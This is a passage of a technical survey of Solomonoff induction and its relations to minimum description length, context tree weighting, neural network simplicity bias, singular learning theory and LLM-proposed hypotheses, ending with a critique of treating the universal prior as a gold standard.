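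The two methods differ mainly in how they treat the prior. Minimum message length requires the user to specify a prior and uses the rounding that minimises the expected total length. Users of minimum description length often avoid a personal prior by deriving the code from the family of hypotheses. Some modern versions of minimum description length encode the data with a mixture of the hypotheses, without discarding any of them.

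### The cost of keeping only the best

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, proved that forecasts from two-part codes converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if the source is on a countable list. But the bound on the total error is exponentially larger than the mixture's. If the source has weight $2^{-K}$, the expected squared errors of the mixture add up to at most $\tfrac12 K\ln 2$. The corresponding bound for the two-part code is

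$$\tfrac12\left(2^K+K\ln 2\right).$$

For $K=10$, the two bounds are 3.5 and 515. For $K=100$, they are 34.7 and about $6\times10^{29}$.

This bound applies to what Poland and Hutter call *dynamic* prediction. The predictor finds the best code for the data followed by a 0 and the best code for the data followed by a 1, then rescales the two forecasts so that they sum to one. *Static* prediction, which is simpler and more common, finds the best hypothesis for the past data and forecasts with it. Its bound has the same order, $2^K$, with a larger constant.

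One of their examples shows that errors of this size can occur. It has 1,024 deterministic hypotheses, each with weight $2^{-10}$. The true one prints 1s forever, and each of the others switches permanently to 0s at a different step, from step 1 to step 1,023. Just before step 500, 525 hypotheses still fit the data, and 524 of them predict another 1, so the mixture gives a 0 a probability of 1/525. Dynamic prediction gives it a probability of 1/2, because it compares one hypothesis that predicts a 1 with one that predicts a 0, and both have the same weight. It leaves out the other 523 hypotheses that predict a 1.

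Legg and colleagues discuss another way to use a single hypothesis, which is to draw one at random for each forecast, with probability equal to its posterior weight. The table includes this method.

| Method | Forecast of a 0 just before step 500 | Total squared error over 1,023 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 1/525 | 0.64 |
| Random draw | 1 with probability 1/525, otherwise 0 | 6.5 on average |
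| Dynamic two-part code | 1/2 | 256 |
| Static two-part code | 0 or 1, depending on how one breaks ties | Between 0 and 1,023 |

The mixture's total log loss over these steps is 10 bits, while the dynamic predictor's is 1,023 bits. Before rescaling, the dynamic predictor assigns probability 1 to both 0 and 1. Rescaling reduces each probability to 1/2, which adds one bit of log loss at every step.

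Static prediction can do even worse on log loss. Suppose the only hypotheses are a fair coin and a program that always prints 0, with equal weights, and the fair coin is the true source. If the first bit is 0, the program's weight rises to two thirds, so the static predictor selects it and assigns probability 1 to another 0. If the next bit is 1, the loss is infinite. The mixture's total loss never exceeds the fair coin's by more than one bit.

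The exponential bound is a worst case, and some of the cases that reach it are fairly harmless. Poland and Hutter consider a fair coin alongside coins that land heads with probability 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on. If there are 1,024 coins with equal weights and the fair one is the source, the static predictor's squared errors total at least 12, while the mixture's total at most 3.5. But the static predictor's expected error falls roughly like $1/n$ for an enormous number of tosses, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable in practice. By contrast, the dynamic predictor's error in the switching example does not fall for 1,023 steps. Poland and Hutter cite later proofs that the harmless pattern always occurs for independent, identically distributed observations if the prior weights decrease fast enough. They left the question open for other sources.

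Keeping the single best hypothesis differs less from averaging over all of them when the list includes every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Poland and Hutter point out in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that the universal mixture is then itself a candidate. The best two-part code for any data is therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than the mixture's code. The single best hypothesis may be a mixture, but finding it is no more computable than calculating $M$.

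### Context tree weighting

Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published *context tree weighting* in 1995. It quickly calculates an exact mixture over a restricted class of hypotheses.

Each hypothesis is a rule that sets the probability of the next bit from the bits just before it, looking back at most $D$ bits. A rule can look further back in some cases than in others. For example, it might use one probability after a 1, a second after 00, and a third after 10. These *contexts* are the leaves of a binary tree. There are 5 possible trees for $D=2$, 458,330 for $D=5$, and more than $2^{500000}$ for $D=20$.

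The coins have unknown biases. If $s$ of the $n$ bits that followed a context were 1s, its coin forecasts another 1 with probability

$$\frac{s+\frac12}{n+1}.$$

This is one of Carnap's rules, with $\gamma=1/2$ and $\lambda=1$.

The method avoids listing the trees. For each context $c$, let $E(c)$ be the probability that a single coin of this kind gives to all the bits that followed $c$. The alternative is to divide those bits between the longer contexts $0c$ and $1c$. The method averages the two possibilities:

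$$P(c)=\tfrac12E(c)+\tfrac12P(0c)\,P(1c).$$

At the maximum depth, $P(c)$ equals $E(c)$. Multiplying out these products gives one term for every tree, so the value for the empty context is the probability of the data under the mixture of all the trees. Each factor of 1/2 adds one bit to a tree's description, so trees with more branches have lower prior weights. A new observation affects only $D+1$ contexts, or 21 when $D=20$.

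With $D=1$, suppose the data are 10101010 and the bit before them was a 0. A single coin gives the data a probability of 0.00107. With separate coins, all four bits after a 0 are 1s, and the forecasts for them multiply to

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac56\times\tfrac78\approx0.273.$$

The four bits after a 1 are all 0s, and together they have the same probability as the four bits after a 0, so the product for all eight bits is 0.0748. The odds are 70 to 1 in favor of separate coins, and the mixture gives a probability of 0.894 that the next bit is 1.

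The regret bound still holds because the method averages over hypotheses instead of choosing one. Its regret against the best rule with two contexts is at most about 24 bits over a million observations, even if an opponent chooses the data. Most of this comes from learning the two biases, at about 10 bits each.

The drawback of context tree weighting is that it covers a much narrower class of hypotheses than $M$ does. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but the last 20 digits appear to give no information about the next one. Context tree weighting with $D=20$ would therefore keep giving 0 and 1 a probability of about 1/2 each, while $M$'s forecasts would converge to the correct digits.

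### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network makes forecasts using many numerical parameters, which training adjusts to fit data. Poland and Hutter observe that training with a penalty against overfitting is an approximate search for the best two-part code. This search produces a single hypothesis, as in static prediction.

Training on many unrelated sequences can instead produce a network that behaves like a mixture. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of randomly chosen programs. Sterkenburg cites the paper as an example of approximating the universal prior in the usual way, by limiting the programs' running time.

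This could work because the forecasts with the lowest expected log loss are those of the distribution $P$ that generated the training sequences. A network trained to minimise log loss on the outputs of time-limited random programs is therefore trained to imitate a time-limited version of $M$. In the earlier example with programs A, B and C, about 98.5% of the outputs that begin with ten 1s continue with another 1. A network that has learned this frequency gives the same forecast as the mixture without representing any of the programs separately.

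A real network only approximates this optimum, and long programs are especially difficult. A given 40-bit program appears about once in a trillion random samples, so training will probably never include it. The network can predict that program's output only if what it has learned from other programs carries over. The time limit also makes the target computable, so Putnam's diagonal argument applies even to a perfectly trained network.

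Other papers connect Solomonoff's theory with large networks. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2024) does so through compression, since a model's total log loss is the length to which it can compress the data. In 2025, Young and Witbrock described transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as approximations of Solomonoff induction.

### Simplicity bias in random networks

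In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) asked which functions a network favors before it sees any data. According to Sterkenburg, they studied a standard fully connected network that computes *Boolean functions*, which turn a fixed number of input bits into one output bit. They drew the network's parameters at random and used each function's frequency as its prior probability. These probabilities tracked $2^{-\tilde K(f)}$, where $\tilde K(f)$ estimates the complexity of function $f$ with a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which shortens data by exploiting repetition. Changing the distribution of the random parameters made little difference.

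A calculation shows how such a prior could help a network generalise. A Boolean function of seven input bits is a table of 128 output bits, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions. Suppose 64 entries are known, which leaves $2^{64}$ possible functions. If these all have equal weight, each missing entry is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose instead that functions are weighted by $2^{-\tilde K(f)}$, and that one remaining function has a complexity of 20 bits while the others have about 128 bits each. The simple function then has a weight of $2^{-20}$, about 18 trillion times the others' total of about $2^{-64}$. The forecasts therefore follow the simple function almost completely, and will be right only if the true function is simple.

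Mingard and colleagues note that the network's prior qualitatively resembles Solomonoff induction, since it includes every function in principle and strongly favors simple ones. Sterkenburg finds the experimental result interesting but sees little use in treating this prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. The network's prior matches a particular type of compressor, although Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures. A Lempel–Ziv compressor would barely shorten the digits of π, even though they have low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg argues that the useful next step is to ask which kinds of data this bias suits. The experiment concerns random parameters, so applying it to trained networks also requires assuming that training favors functions in roughly the same proportions.

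### Singular integrals

A network's parameters vary continuously, whereas $M$ is a sum over separate programs. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, September 2026) proves a connection between the two. The paper contains no experiments.

For a model with parameters $w$ and prior density $\varphi(w)$, the *evidence* is the average probability that the model gives to the observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

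$$Z_n=\int\varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i\mid w)\,dw.$$

This is the mixture's probability for a continuous family. Troiani and Murfet construct a single monotone machine that reproduces it closely for every $n$.

1. The machine starts with the whole range of parameters as its current cell.
2. Before observation $t$, it divides the cell into smaller ones and picks one at random according to the prior. It repeats this until no parameter in the cell gives the next observation a log probability that differs from the centre's by more than $1/t^2$.
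3. It prints an observation drawn from the probabilities at the centre of the cell, and continues with observation $t+1$.

The differences add up to at most $1+1/4+1/9+\dots=\pi^2/6$, no matter how long the data is. The machine's probability for any data is therefore within a factor of $e^{\pi^2/6}$, or about 5.2, of $Z_n$. By dominance, $M$'s total log loss exceeds that of the continuous mixture by at most the length of the machine's code plus 2.4 bits.

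In the worked example, two parameters between 0 and 1 have a uniform prior, and the next bit is a 1 with probability $(4+w_1+w_2)/16$. The machine prints the first bit using the centre of the square of possible parameter values, where this probability is 5/16. It picks a quadrant before the second bit, subdivides twice more before the third, and does not subdivide again before the fourth.

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes how $Z_n$ behaves when different parameters give the same forecasts, as often happens in neural networks. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and some technical conditions hold, the new theorem gives

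$$-\log M(x_{1:n})\le nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1).$$

Here $L_n(w_0)$ is the average log loss of the best parameter, and the last term stays bounded with high probability. The *learning coefficient* $\lambda$ measures how many parameters effectively matter, and $m$ is a correction called its multiplicity. In ordinary statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In the worked example, only the sum of the two parameters affects the forecasts, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1 if the true sum lies strictly between 0 and 2. After a million observations, the parameters then add about 10 bits instead of 20.

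The theorem gives only an upper bound on the code length. Other programs may describe the same data much more briefly, so the theorem does not show that a model with a small learning coefficient is simple in Kolmogorov's sense. It also requires the model to give every possible observation at least some fixed positive probability. Applying it to trained networks leaves a further gap, because $Z_n$ averages over all parameters, while training usually selects one set. Troiani and Murfet's machine was inspired by a two-part code that Urdshals and colleagues described in 2025, which keeps a single distribution from the model. If the source belongs to the model, this code is also about $\lambda\log n$ longer than one that uses the true probabilities. That result does not show that training finds such a distribution.

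### Hypotheses written by a language model

In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) used hypotheses written in ordinary English. They took their tasks from Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one colored 5-by-5 grid into another. They gave GPT-4 a few examples, and it generated 6 or 20 possible rules, such as "Objects propagate vertically up and down until blocked."

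Each rule's score was its simplicity times the fraction of cells it predicted correctly in the examples. Simplicity fell linearly with the rule's length in *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model processes, from 1 for the shortest rule towards 0 for the longest. The method used the scores as weights and chose the color with the most total weight for each cell of a new grid. The comparison method, *Bayesian model averaging*, gave every rule the same prior weight and used a likelihood for the examples.

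| Task | Rules | Cells correct, simplicity score | Cells correct, Bayesian averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns shift up and down alternately | 6 | 16 of 25 (64%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Objects move to the centre | 6 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Columns shift up and down alternately | 20 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The total difference is three cells out of 75, far too few to show that either method is better. Barber and colleagues also conclude that their score gave better-calibrated confidence. The score was less confident than Bayesian averaging on the two harder tasks, where both methods made many mistakes. But on the task that both solved completely, it gave some cells a probability of about 0.8 where Bayesian averaging gave at least 0.96. Three grids are too few to establish calibration, which has to be judged over many forecasts. The paper also contradicts itself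 about which method spreads its weight more evenly.

The score resembles Solomonoff induction less than its name suggests, because it treats both rule length and data differently. If the rules range from 20 to 60 tokens, a 30-token rule has a simplicity of 0.75, compared with 1 for a 20-token rule. Under a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, those ten extra tokens would divide the weight by 1,024 even at one bit per token. Getting 24 cells right instead of 23 raises the score by about 4%, whereas in a likelihood with ten colors and an error rate of 10%, one more correct cell multiplies the weight by 81. Bayesian averaging with a length-based prior would have been closer to Solomonoff's theory.

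Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no scoring scheme can recover a rule that the language model did not propose. In both column-shifting tasks, none of the proposed rules fully captured the transformation. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of what newer models would propose.

### The gold-standard dispute

In 1997 Solomonoff described algorithmic probability as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that idealised agents with a Solomonoff prior could set a gold standard for learning among several agents.

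Sterkenburg presents the case for this view before criticising it. Philosophers often study standards of rationality that no limited person can meet but that people can approach, and $M$ could be such a standard for prediction. If we limit the programs' running time and other quantities, the forecasts approach those of $M$ as the limits rise. Progress in machine learning through more computation might then count as progress towards this ideal.

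His main objection is that every computable method counts as an approximation of some universal prior. For example, we can build a universal machine on which the one-bit code 0 selects Laplace's rule and the code for every other hypothesis begins with 1. An approximation that considers only one-bit codes then makes exactly the same forecasts as Laplace's rule. The same construction works for a perverse rule that always bets against the most frequent bit so far. Describing current methods as approximations of Solomonoff induction therefore does not distinguish them from any other computable methods.

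A defender can reply that the construction covers only one stage of an approximation. If we keep the machine fixed and raise the limits, other hypotheses enter the mixture, and the procedure eventually learns to predict the sequence 101010…, which Laplace's rule never does. This reply gives "approximation" a clear meaning for a procedure that can use ever more computation, but it does not apply to a single finished system. More computation can also make a forecast worse for a while, as in the earlier search involving program E.

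Another reply is to fix a natural machine in advance, such as a standard programming language, on which the perverse rule has no especially short code. Sterkenburg answers that this goes beyond the theory, which justifies all universal priors equally because they converge for every computable source. Any computable approximation loses that guarantee, and this loss also causes Neth's dilemma. Arguing for a particular machine then means arguing for a particular *inductive bias*, a set of assumptions that suits some data and not others. Sterkenburg thinks researchers would do better to examine those assumptions directly. Without them, he thinks the advice to approximate $M$ amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

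The theory does support some more specific advice, such as averaging rival hypotheses instead of keeping only the best one when many of them agree on the next observation. In the switching example, averaging reduced the log loss from 1,023 bits to 10. But the proof works for any countable list of hypotheses, and context tree weighting achieves a similar guarantee without using $M$, so the result is a good argument for mixtures in general rather than for the universal prior in particular.

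$M$ adds a regret bound relative to every computable predictor. Researchers can show that an existing method falls short of this standard on a real data set by finding a better method, but they have no general way to confirm that a method comes close. This is because any good compressor gives an upper limit on $M$'s loss, up to a constant, but no algorithm produces lower limits that converge to that loss.
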